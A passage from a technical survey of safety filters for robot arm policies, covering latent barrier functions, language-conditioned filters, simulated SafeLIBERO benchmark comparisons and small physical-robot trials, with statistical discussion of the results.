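Both filters switch to the fallback policy when V falls too low. A barrier filter, which alters commands instead, needs a V that falls gradually as danger approaches. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels doesn't provide such a V.

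If ℓ is the wall robot's clearance, V shrinks steadily as the robot approaches at speed. If ℓ is instead 1 in every safe state and −1 in every failed one, V is 1 wherever the robot can still stop and −1 everywhere else. A barrier condition that requires V to keep at least 90% of its value at each step then allows every command until one would make stopping impossible, so the filter does not slow the robot earlier.

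The researchers connect the two functions with a theorem about Lipschitz constants, which measure the steepest slope of a function. Let L_ℓ be the constant for ℓ and L_V the constant for V. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step of motion can increase the distance between two nearby states. If γ·L_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ·max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ·L_f) }

The proof compares V at two states a distance d apart. If the current score ℓ determines the minimum in the value equation, V differs by at most L_ℓ·d. If the future value determines it, the proof applies the same command in both states. The next states are then at most L_f·d apart, which gives

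L_V ≤ (1 − γ)·L_ℓ + γ·L_f·L_V

Solving for L_V gives the second term of the theorem.

The theorem proves that a gently sloping ℓ is enough to keep V gently sloping, but not that a steep ℓ always makes V steep. The evidence for a steep ℓ making V steep comes from the simulations. The theorem's condition on γ·L_f is also hard to meet. With γ at 0.995, the value used for training, the distance between two states may grow by only about 0.5% in one step. Contact easily breaks this limit, because a slightly harder push can decide whether a block falls.

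The researchers changed the classifier's training objective to get a smoother ℓ from the same labels. One term raises the scores of safe states and lowers those of failed ones. A second term samples points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalises slopes that differ from a small target. A third term keeps the sign of ℓ correct. In a simulated car test, the new objective cut the largest change in ℓ between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy.

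They also changed the training data for the value function V. Reinforcement learning normally explores the fallback policy's cautious commands, which leaves V unreliable for the commands that the task policy issues. They therefore took half of the training trajectories from a task policy. Without this change, the filter allowed erratic motion and spills in 20% of trials when a physical arm tried to lift a bag of Skittles.

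The filter samples up to 7,600 commands, discards those that break the barrier condition and sends the remaining command most similar to the nominal action. This takes about 10 milliseconds. The filter can't use a quadratic program because the learned model isn't control-affine.

The main hardware test used a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to grasp the bag. Each version ran 20 times from each of three starting positions:

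| Filter | Training of ℓ | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Smooth | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Altering | Yes-or-no | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Altering | Smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Of the four versions, only the one with both a smooth ℓ and a filter that alters commands lifted the bag safely in more than 38% of trials. The switching filter stalled even with a smooth ℓ, so labels weren't the only cause of stalling.

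Most of the improvement came from the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. With the smooth, altering filter, every trial from that position succeeded. From the position where the policy's grasp varied, only 40% of trials with this filter succeeded, partly because the filter's corrections sometimes pushed the policy into situations unlike those in its demonstrations.

### One filter for many constraints

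All of these filters protect against a fixed set of failures, and adding another failure means retraining the value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from Washington University in St. Louis, instead trains one filter that takes its constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5 processes the text together with the camera images and the robot's position. The software averages the resulting 968 vectors and gives the average to the value function.

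The researchers tested the filter only in simulation, on 50 scenes per task. They also trained a version that received exact object positions:

| Task and measure | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collided with a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: finished | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collided with a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
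| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: grasped only the correct ones | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: finished | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The stacking results show that the filter responds to the wording, because the unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong block first. The filter is weak protection against collisions. It allowed them in nearly half the scenes even when it had exact positions, so better vision alone wouldn't solve the problem. Sometimes it steered the arm away from one forbidden object and into another. With camera images, it also had trouble telling whether the arm was touching an object or only in front of it.

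The filter distinguished forbidden objects from harmless ones. When the researchers sent the arm towards each in turn in the block-moving task, it touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the harmless one in 74%. Most of this difference disappeared with objects that the filter hadn't encountered in training, for which the rates were 52% and 60%.

The filter also ran too slowly for a real arm. Choosing a command took about 220 milliseconds, but the control cycle allowed only 50, so the simulation had to pause until the command was ready. Sending the fallback policy's command directly took 43 milliseconds and gave similar collision rates, but with camera images the robot completed only 33% of its three-block stacks.

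### Vision-language models as failure judges

Latent filters learn from labeled images, and Nakamura and colleagues suggested that vision-language models could supply the labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven models on 250 images of failures and 250 of non-failures. Each image combined an outside view with one from the robot's wrist, and the prompt named the objects to avoid. The correct answers came from the simulator's records, and any direct or indirect contact with a forbidden object counted as a failure.

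| Model | Failures detected | Non-failures passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Gemini Robotics-ER had the best overall accuracy but missed 109 of the 250 failures. RoboBrain2.0 detected more of them only because it labelled most images as failures. Several other models labelled almost everything as safe.

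If Gemini Robotics-ER labelled training images, it would mark 436 of every 1,000 failures as safe. A classifier can tolerate some random errors, but if the model consistently missed contacts hidden behind the gripper, the classifier would learn to treat those contacts as safe. The model would also be a poor live monitor, because if one image in 100 showed a failure, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

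The researchers therefore trained their filters on distances taken from the simulator. They also asked the models which of two images was safer, and GPT-5.5 did best. Such comparisons could be more useful than single labels because they capture degrees of safety, which a smooth ℓ requires.

### What remains of the guarantee

The reachability proof requires a correct motion model, a correct failure set and an exact value function. A latent filter learns all three from data. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution to their equation would guarantee safety only in the world as the model represents it. Their working filter approximates that solution and has no formal guarantee.

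Small errors in V can matter more than its average accuracy suggests, because a switching filter intervenes only at the edge of the learned safe set, where V is close to zero and an error is most likely to change V's sign. Intervening at a threshold above zero leaves some room for error, but none of these studies proves how much is enough.

Some narrower results can still be proved. Conformal prediction limits UNISafe's false alarms on familiar data, and the Lipschitz theorem limits the slope of V under its assumptions. Neither bounds how often the robot spills, but testing the whole system can provide a statistical bound. If the robot spilled nothing in 60 independent trials, we could say with 95% confidence that its true spill rate under the same conditions was below about 5%. As the M&M's bags show, a small change in conditions can mean that this figure no longer applies.

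A designer can at least keep the proof against collisions by placing a geometric filter after the latent one, so that the proof also covers the latent filter's corrections. But the geometric filter may change a command that was keeping the bag level, and the sweets could spill.

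## Simulated benchmarks of filtered robot policies

The four geometric filters for VLA models (AEGIS, KNOWS, VLPSA and Agarwal's) have all been tested by their developers on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu and colleagues built to evaluate AEGIS.

### What SafeLIBERO measures

SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which the arm rarely comes near anything it could knock over. It uses 16 tasks from four LIBERO suites. The Spatial suite varies the scene layout, Object varies the item to pick up, Goal varies the command, and Long combines several steps in each task. Each task has two scenes, one with an obstacle close to the target object (Level I) and one with an obstacle in the arm's path (Level II). With 50 random placements per scene, the 32 scenes give 1,600 episodes. The robot has 15 seconds to finish a task, or 27.5 seconds in the Long suite.

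An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimetre. The episode then continues, so the robot can hit the obstacle and still complete its task. Researchers therefore report collision avoidance and task success separately, and some also report safe success, which requires both.

Under the 1-millimetre limit, a light brush and a smashed bottle both count as collisions. This matters little without a filter, because the obstacle in Agarwal's unfiltered runs moved by a median of 148 millimetres. With his filter, the median displacement in the remaining collisions was 33 millimetres.

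### Three evaluations of AEGIS

Three research groups have measured AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, each with a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO:

| Evaluation | Avoidance, no filter | Avoidance, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, all motions | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
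| Agarwal (Purdue) | 16.6% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues (Caltech) | 23.1% | 73.0% | 49.1% | 68.1% |

In Agarwal's tests, which measured collisions rather than avoidance, the collision rate fell from 83.4% to 30.8%. In the translation-only tests, the robot could move its gripper but not turn it. This restriction suits the benchmark because the arm mostly reaches down from above.

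The rows are not comparable. Hu and colleagues and Agarwal used different vision-language models to identify the obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle label, so it could not guard the wrong object. They also ran the controllers at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz and slightly changed the criteria for completing a task.

The Caltech group also counted collisions differently. The simulator uses simplified shapes, so it sometimes registers contact across a visible gap. The group counted a collision only if the visible shapes overlapped or the obstacle moved without any recorded contact. This left 89% of the collisions in runs without a filter but only 41% of those in runs with the group's own filter, VLPSA.

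The unfiltered policy's avoidance rate varies by more than six percentage points between rows, so a four-point difference between two AEGIS figures means little. Comparisons within a row are more informative. AEGIS reduced collisions by 62% to 73% in every row, and two of the three groups were testing it as a competitor to their own filters.

Task success also rose in every row, although AEGIS does nothing to help the robot with its task. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object the robot has to pick up.

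### Fewer collisions against more finished tasks

The Caltech filter protects the whole arm and any object it holds, while AEGIS protects only the gripper. In the Caltech tests, the robot collided in 8.8% of episodes with this broader protection and in 27.0% with AEGIS, about three times as many. But safe success was slightly lower, at 52.1% against 54.4%. The published rates determine how the episodes divide into four outcomes:

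| Outcome | No filter | AEGIS | VLPSA without held-object protection | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, no collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| Finished, with a collision | 30.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfinished, no collision | 4.8% | 18.6% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Unfinished, with a collision | 46.1% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 5.4% |

VLPSA's collision rate was 18 percentage points lower than AEGIS's, but its share of episodes in which the robot neither collided nor finished was 20 points higher. Protecting the held object raised collision avoidance from 76.7% to 91.2% with almost no change in that share.

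Which filter is better depends on how bad a collision is. Suppose a safely finished task is worth one unit, a collision subtracts c units, and a task finished after a collision is worth nothing. AEGIS then scores 0.544 − 0.270·c per episode and VLPSA scores 0.521 − 0.088·c, so VLPSA scores higher if c is more than about 0.13. If a task finished after a collision is still worth one unit, c has to exceed about 0.7. The penalty for knocking a milk carton might be below 0.7, but the penalty for hitting a person would be far above it.

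The averages also obscure differences between suites. VLPSA had a higher safe success rate than AEGIS in the Long suite (50.2% versus 26.0%) but a lower one in the Goal suite (53.2% versus 76.8%). VLPSA did worst in the Object suite, where the robot finished only 39.0% of tasks, compared with 49.5% without a filter, but safe success still nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

The overall difference in safe success is too small to favour either filter. Wilkinson and colleagues give each figure a margin of 2.4 percentage points, and the filters' ranking reverses if they count collisions by the original 1-millimetre rule. They also treat all episodes as independent when calculating the margins, although 50 episodes share each scene, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Agarwal avoids this problem by averaging the episodes within each scene before testing for significance.

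His own results show a smaller trade-off. When he guarded the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, collisions with stationary hazards fell from 31.3% to 25.2%. Task success fell from 65.6% to 61.6%, and safe success rose from 51.6% to 52.9%, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Hazards that move

Agarwal also created a benchmark with moving hazards, using 13 scenes and 624 episodes for each of six conditions. The hazard stays still, circles with a radius of 25 millimetres, shuttles back and forth over 300 millimetres, or moves 50, 150 or 300 millimetres away and stops. It moves at 5 centimetres a second. A collision here is a displacement of more than 1 millimetre from the hazard's scripted position. The averages over the six conditions were:

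| Filter | Collision | Collision with recorded contact | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 31.9% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The second column counts only collisions in which the simulator recorded the robot touching the hazard. By this stricter measure, Agarwal's filter removed three quarters of collisions, compared with 58% by the usual measure. The figures differ because fewer than half of the collisions that remained with his filter involved a recorded contact. In the others, something else may have pushed the hazard.

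Agarwal's filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its advantage in safe success was not significant. With the circling hazard, AEGIS had a safe success rate of 50.3%, compared with 48.7% for Agarwal's filter, even though AEGIS's keep-out region never moved.

OSCBF is a barrier filter that corrects the motor torques instead of the motion command. Its model of the robot doesn't extend to the open fingertips, so its poor result isn't evidence against filtering torques. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a tighter ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300-millimetre condition fell to 25.8%, which was not significantly different from his own filter's. The margin around the hazard and the robot can therefore matter as much as the control method.

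The unfiltered robot disturbed a stationary hazard in 83.5% of episodes but one that moved 300 millimetres away in only 46.0%. Such a hazard often leaves the arm's path, so this is not the hardest kind of motion to deal with. *Your Model Already Knows* describes a more demanding test, in which an obstacle moves adversarially for 1.5 seconds. The UCLA researchers compared KNOWS with a filter that fixes one obstacle's position at the start, as AEGIS does, but receives the exact outline from the simulator. They counted contact with any object other than the target as a collision. Averaged over the four suites, their collision rates were:

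| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The fixed filter was slightly better when nothing moved, probably because it had exact information about the scene. The filter gave almost no protection once the obstacle moved. *Your Model Already Knows* reports roughly the same collision rate for KNOWS in both cases.

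How often a filter needs to update depends on the hazard's speed. In Agarwal's 300-millimetre condition, the collision rate stayed between 23% and 25% whether his software measured the hazard's position at every control step or once a second. A hazard moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 20 centimetres in four seconds, and with updates that far apart the rate was 30%, about the same as with no updates.

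### How many collisions perception explains

Perception errors are an obvious explanation for the collisions that remain. Agarwal tested this by replacing parts of his perception software with exact data from the simulator, in the condition where the hazard moves 300 millimetres away:

| Information about the hazard | Collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% | 67.6% | 42.2% |
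| Camera-based shape, position fixed at the start | 30.3% | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| Camera-based shape and tracking | 22.4% | 64.6% | 56.4% |
| Camera-based shape, exact motion | 20.2% | 68.6% | 60.9% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% | 65.9% | 60.1% |

With the filter running, perfect information reduced collisions from 22.4% to 18.4%, so imperfect perception accounts for less than a fifth of them. Tracking the hazard matters more, but the version with a fixed position also used a different description of the object, which may explain part of the gap between the two versions.

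The other collisions must come from the robot or from known gaps in the filter, such as the unguarded elbow and the approximate prediction of the forearm's motion. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so a designer can't use it to decide which one to fix first.

This result conflicts with Hu and colleagues' view that AEGIS's remaining collisions are mainly due to perception. They report no comparable experiment. On the static benchmark, Agarwal's gripper-only version still had collisions in 21.9% of episodes with exact information, compared with 31.3% when it relied on cameras. AEGIS may depend more on perception than Agarwal's filter does, but better cameras alone are unlikely to bring its collisions close to zero.

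### Corrections that take the policy outside its training

A policy trained by imitation is reliable only in situations similar to its demonstrations. When a filter changes the robot's path, it can move the arm somewhere the demonstrators never went. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height rare in the training data. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task.

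Blocking one motion can disrupt the rest of an action chunk. Suppose the policy plans to lower the gripper by 5 centimetres over ten commands and then close it around a bowl. If the filter blocks the downward motion because of a nearby carton, the gripper is still 5 centimetres too high when the command to close arrives, so it misses the bowl. The next camera images show a closed, empty gripper above the bowl. If no demonstration contained that situation, the policy has no example of how to recover.

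Longer tasks give these errors more time to accumulate. With all motions allowed, AEGIS raised task success in the three shorter suites of Hu and colleagues' tests but lowered it in the Long suite, from 54.3% to 46.3%. KNOWS also reduced success on long tasks with stationary obstacles, from 58.5% to 49.0% at Level I and from 47.0% to 35.0% at Level II. However, AEGIS raised success in the Long suite when the gripper couldn't turn. A filter raises task success when it prevents more failures from accidents than it causes by confusing the policy.

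Agarwal found another sign that filtering makes the policy's task harder. To make π0.5 faster, he shortened its input and halved the steps it takes to generate a chunk. This did not significantly change task success in the 300-millimetre condition without the filter, but with the filter, success fell by 4.2 percentage points while the collision rate stayed about the same. The simplified policy may be less able to recover when a correction moves it off course, but he did not test this explanation.

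Hu and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations that start from the positions into which a filter pushes the arm. Agarwal proposes giving the policy information about the corrections so that it can replan. Other researchers intervene before the robot starts to execute the policy's plan.

### Accepting or rejecting whole chunks

Most recent policies generate actions with some randomness, so the same images and instruction can produce different action chunks. A filter can therefore reject a bad chunk and sample another. The robot then executes actions the policy generated, which should keep it closer to situations the policy was trained on than an external correction would.

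Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, train a network to make this decision. The network receives the instruction, the camera images, the robot's joint state and the proposed chunk, and estimates whether the chunk is acceptable. To label the training data without human annotators, the researchers use a second network, called a critic, that estimates the future reward V from each situation. They score a chunk of K actions by its advantage:

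A = reward during the chunk + γ^K·H·V(after) − V(before)

Here γ is a discount factor, and H is 0 if the robot collides or drops something during the chunk and 1 otherwise. Suppose V is 0.6 before the chunk and 0.7 after it, with no immediate reward and negligible discounting. The advantage is then 0.1 if nothing goes wrong and −0.6 if the robot collides. The researchers also lower the score of chunks that end shortly before a failure, because a bad motion may not cause an accident until later.

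On held-out data, the network let through 2% of unacceptable chunks. It raised the average task success of the RynnVLA-002 policy on the ordinary LIBERO benchmark from 30.8% to 37.6%. This gain is weak evidence about safety, because LIBERO has none of SafeLIBERO's added obstacles and task success doesn't measure how often the arm hit something. The 30.8% baseline is also low for LIBERO, where the best models now complete nearly every task.

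Each check takes about 184 milliseconds, so if the network rejects two chunks and accepts the third, the checks alone take more than half a second. The method also works only if the policy proposes at least one safe chunk, whereas a barrier filter can construct a safe command itself. A chunk-level check could catch a bad plan early, but it would need a faster filter behind it to handle moving objects.

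### Steering the action generator

π0.5 generates its action chunks by *flow matching*. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns them into usable commands in about ten steps. At each step, a network calculates how the whole chunk should change, and the software moves it a tenth of the way. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, insert a safety correction into this process:

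1. After each generation step, the software adds up the commands in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper will be after each of its ten actions.
2. It calculates the clearance B from the obstacle at each predicted position, with a margin of 1 centimetre.
3. It checks that B_j ≥ (1 − γ)·B_{j−1} for every action j, with γ set to 0.9. The clearance may therefore shrink by at most 90% from one action to the next.
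4. If the chunk fails this check, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the ten commands that satisfies the condition, and the software adds that change to the chunk.
5. The network continues from the corrected chunk, so it can adapt the remaining commands to the new path.

This method can spread a correction over time. Suppose the gripper would hit a bottle on its eighth action unless it moved 4 centimetres to one side. The smallest change to the commands shifts each of the first eight actions by half a centimetre. A filter that checks only the next command would do nothing until the bottle was close, and would then have to slow the arm or turn it sharply.

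Two earlier motion planners, SafeFlow and SafeFlowMatcher, also apply barrier conditions during flow matching, but their developers train them for particular tasks. English and colleagues apply the idea to a general policy without retraining it. They compare their method with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO:

| Suite | Avoidance, AEGIS | Avoidance, guided generation | Task success, AEGIS | Task success, guided generation |
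|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 75.5% | 76.5% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Goal | 81.5% | 88.3% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Object | 74.8% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Long | 79.6% | 82.5% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| Average | 77.9% | 82.8% | 68.1% | 81.6% |

The gain in the Long suite would be expected if guidance during generation kept the policy closer to its training. But the comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, the new method received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to estimate them from images. Second, the AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues published for translation only.

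The new method also seems to have had more time, which could let a robot finish tasks that would otherwise count as failures. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes in the Object suite after 300 steps, but English and colleagues report an average of 484 steps for one scene in that suite. To isolate the effect of guidance, researchers would have to give both methods the same obstacle positions and time limit.

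Like AEGIS, the method guards only the gripper. It represents each obstacle as a sphere, which fits some objects badly. In one Object scene, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. Because the method corrects a chunk before the robot executes it, it can't on its own respond to an obstacle that moves during execution.

### Training safety into the policy

Instead of relying on a filter, a policy can be trained to avoid danger itself. SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, does this through reinforcement learning with safety constraints. Hu and colleagues object that retraining is expensive and that training usually turns safety into a penalty, which the policy can trade against reward. If finishing a task adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 0.2, the policy gains by colliding whenever that raises its chance of finishing by more than 20 percentage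 points. A larger penalty would discourage this but would still not limit what the policy does in an unfamiliar situation.

Developers can also train robots on safer demonstrations. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 19,664 demonstrations without collisions. For each task, a person specified a few key gripper positions, and the motion planner CuRobo computed many collision-free paths through them. The researchers fine-tuned eight VLA models on these paths and tested them among table clutter, near people, and around hands holding objects. If the robot violated any safety constraint, the episode ended as a failure.

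π0.5 had the highest overall success rate. Among familiar obstacles on a table, it collided in only 2.7% of episodes and finished 58.0%. Around unfamiliar objects held in unfamiliar hand positions, it collided in 10.0% and finished 51.3%. These are far fewer collisions than the same kind of model had on SafeLIBERO without a filter, where it had learned from LIBERO's largely obstacle-free tasks. The scenes and rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that much of the danger on SafeLIBERO comes from what the demonstrations left out.

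The policy also seems to have learned more than a fixed detour. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles, it moved straight to the target, although every demonstration had curved around an obstacle. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, collisions in the harder hand test fell only from 12.7% to 10.0%. If each figure comes from the benchmark's usual 150 trials, the difference is about four collisions, which could easily be chance. CuRobo, which had the exact positions of everything in the scene, finished 87.0% of the same tasks without a collision.

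Trained avoidance has a drawback similar to that of filtering. In both of these tests, nearly 40% of episodes ended without a collision but with the task unfinished. The arm hesitated, swung back and forth, got stuck in an awkward position or reached for the wrong object.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for improving the policy. Their benchmark has 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as excessive force, hot surfaces, arms that come too close together and actions in the wrong order. It measures near misses as well as violations. If a robot must stay 5 centimetres from a hot pan and the warning zone extends 3 centimetres further, passing at 4 centimetres is a violation and passing at 6 adds to a running safety cost.

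Lyu and colleagues found that weaker policies failed more dangerously. Changes to the scene or the camera images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did. They conclude that safety depends on how well a policy perceives the scene, understands its task and controls its motion, so a filter added afterwards isn't enough on its own. Most of the filters tested on SafeLIBERO would not prevent excessive force on the target object or a step performed too early.

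Their results don't establish that greater ability makes a policy safe. Even their strongest policy completed some tasks unsafely, and the policies differ in many ways besides ability. In a counterexample from SafeLIBERO, where Hu and colleagues allowed only translation, π0.5 finished 50.9% of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, finished only 22.8%, but they avoided collisions at similarly low rates of 18.7% and 15.1%. Skill at a task did little to prevent collisions when the training included few obstacles.

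A filter's designer can add a constraint for a new hazard while the robot is in use, without retraining the policy, but the filter protects only against hazards that its sensors detect and its constraints describe. Training can cover hazards that are hard to express as a distance, but it sets no explicit limit on the robot's motion. Combining the two could help, because a policy that already steers around obstacles would need fewer corrections and would be more familiar with the detours a filter imposes. The SafeLIBERO evaluations did not test this combination, because their filters all corrected policies that had learned from demonstrations without such obstacles.

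## Trials on physical robots

The largest counted trial of a geometric filter on a physical arm found that broader training helps a filtered policy. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the trial at the Technical University of Munich and reported it in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. Other trials are much smaller, and several consist of a few filmed runs.

### A filter with and without broader demonstrations

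Huang and colleagues put a filter modelled on AEGIS on a Franka Panda arm with two depth cameras. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut, and in every run an obstacle stood on the direct path. The researchers trained two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 50 direct demonstrations per task plus 150 of one of three kinds:

- Direct demonstrations go straight to the goal, past obstacles that aren't in the way.
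- Varied demonstrations curve or shift to one side, with no obstacle present.
- Avoidance demonstrations go over or around an obstacle that blocks the path.

Each version ran 20 times per task. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot finished:

| Filter and extra demonstrations | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct | 30% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
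| Filter, direct | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Filter, varied | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, avoidance | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The robot collided in all 80 runs without the filter and in none of the 240 with it. But with the filter and only direct demonstrations, π0.5 almost never finished. Varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, although they contained no obstacles and the total number of demonstrations was the same. With only 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still finished the sponge task in at least half its runs.

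Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a short proof. They measure how much two distributions of states differ, on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose the direct demonstrations differ by 1.6 from the states the filtered robot visits, and the varied ones by 0.8. A mixture of 50 direct and 150 varied demonstrations then differs by at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0. The proof assumes that the varied demonstrations are closer to those states, which is hard to check before running the filtered robot. It also doesn't show that closer data produce a better policy, and the evidence for that is the measured success rates.

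π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the demonstrations. When trained on varied demonstrations, it avoided collisions without the filter in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of those with unfamiliar ones. When trained on avoidance demonstrations, it did so in 65% and 35%, respectively.

Hu and colleagues tested their AEGIS filter on a Franka Panda arm, with one external stereo camera and one on the wrist. They used a version of π0.5 without further training and tried two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. In their video, the unfiltered arm hits the obstacles and the filtered arm avoids them. They call this consistent with their simulations but give no counts. In those simulations, AEGIS still had collisions in about 31% of episodes with all motions allowed. A filter with that collision rate would complete four independent runs without a collision 23%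 of the time, so one clean run of each arrangement would reveal little about the rate.

### Braking along the planned path

A filter can also keep the policy in familiar situations by changing only the arm's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, developed such a *path-consistent* filter, called PACS, for diffusion policies. These policies generate action chunks in much the same way as π0.5. PACS works as follows:

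1. It turns an action chunk into a path for the joints and computes the fastest smooth motion along it within the arm's limits.
2. In each safety cycle, up to 1,000 times a second, it plans one more step of this motion followed by braking to a stop on the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this plan, and all the space that a person could reach. The second calculation allows for the person's maximum speed, sensor delay and measurement errors.
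4. If the plan meets the safety rule, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it follows the braking part of the last plan that passed.

The safety proof uses the same induction as the proof for model predictive shielding. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs aren't unusual merely because the arm is slow or stationary.

The safety rule depends on the task. When the arm sorts blocks beside a person, it must stop before the person can touch it. When it feeds someone or takes a block from their hand, it may make contact if its kinetic energy is low enough. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move, 0.014 for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 for the fork near a face. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.51, 0.12 and 0.03 metres a second.

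Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a Franka FR3 arm, with 30 runs per condition:

| Task | Policy | Finished, no filter | Finished, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA, a small VLA model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

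With PACS, the arm never violated its safety rule and finished about as often as it did without PACS. Every run without PACS included a violation. A violation means that the arm was moving too fast while contact with a person was possible in the worst case, whether or not contact occurred. The researchers therefore scored PACS by the rule it enforces and did not measure how many impacts it prevented.

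A barrier filter finished 13 of 30 sorting runs, compared with 24 of 30 for PACS. If the two filters were equally good and the runs independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The barrier filter often pushed the arm away from the person and into positions the policy couldn't recover from.

Sorting suits PACS because people eventually move their hands away. Huang and colleagues point out that path-consistent braking can't steer around an obstacle that stays on the path. In their sponge and drawer tasks, it would have stopped the arm until the obstacle moved. A designer could use braking for people and detours for stationary objects, but the software would then have to tell them apart reliably.

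PACS is also the only filter here with counted runs beside people, in the sorting and handover tasks. For the counted feeding runs, the researchers used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and they fed a real person only as a demonstration.

### Two small counted trials

Agarwal tested his filter on an SO-101, a small low-cost arm, with one external depth camera. The four tasks included putting a white sugar cube in a cup. A person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. He ran four episodes of each task with the filter and four without it. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. It completed the placement in 11 filtered episodes and 13 unfiltered ones.

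These counts give wide exact 95% confidence intervals for the true contact rates, about 4% to 46% with the filter and 41% to 89% without it. The slight overlap between the intervals doesn't settle whether the filter helped, but Fisher's exact test compares the two groups directly. It takes the 14 contacts as given and calculates how often random assignment to the two groups would split them at least as unevenly as 3 and 11. The two-sided p-value is about 0.011, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if all 32 episodes are independent.

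The episodes probably aren't independent, because episodes of the same task share the same objects and layout. In the extreme case, where all four episodes of a task always turn out alike, each group would have only four independent results. A split of one in four against three in four would arise by chance about half the time. Agarwal calls the sample small and doesn't apply the statistical tests he used for his simulations.

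The hand-carried hazard also adds uncertainty, because nobody can repeat the movement exactly and a person who knows whether the filter is on may move differently without meaning to. Randomising the order of the episodes and hiding the filter's status from that person would help.

With the filter, 13 episodes were free of contact and 11 ended in placement, so between 8 and 11 must have ended in placement without contact. Without the filter, the number is between 2 and 5. The filter therefore raised the number of safe completions in this sample, even though total placements fell by two.

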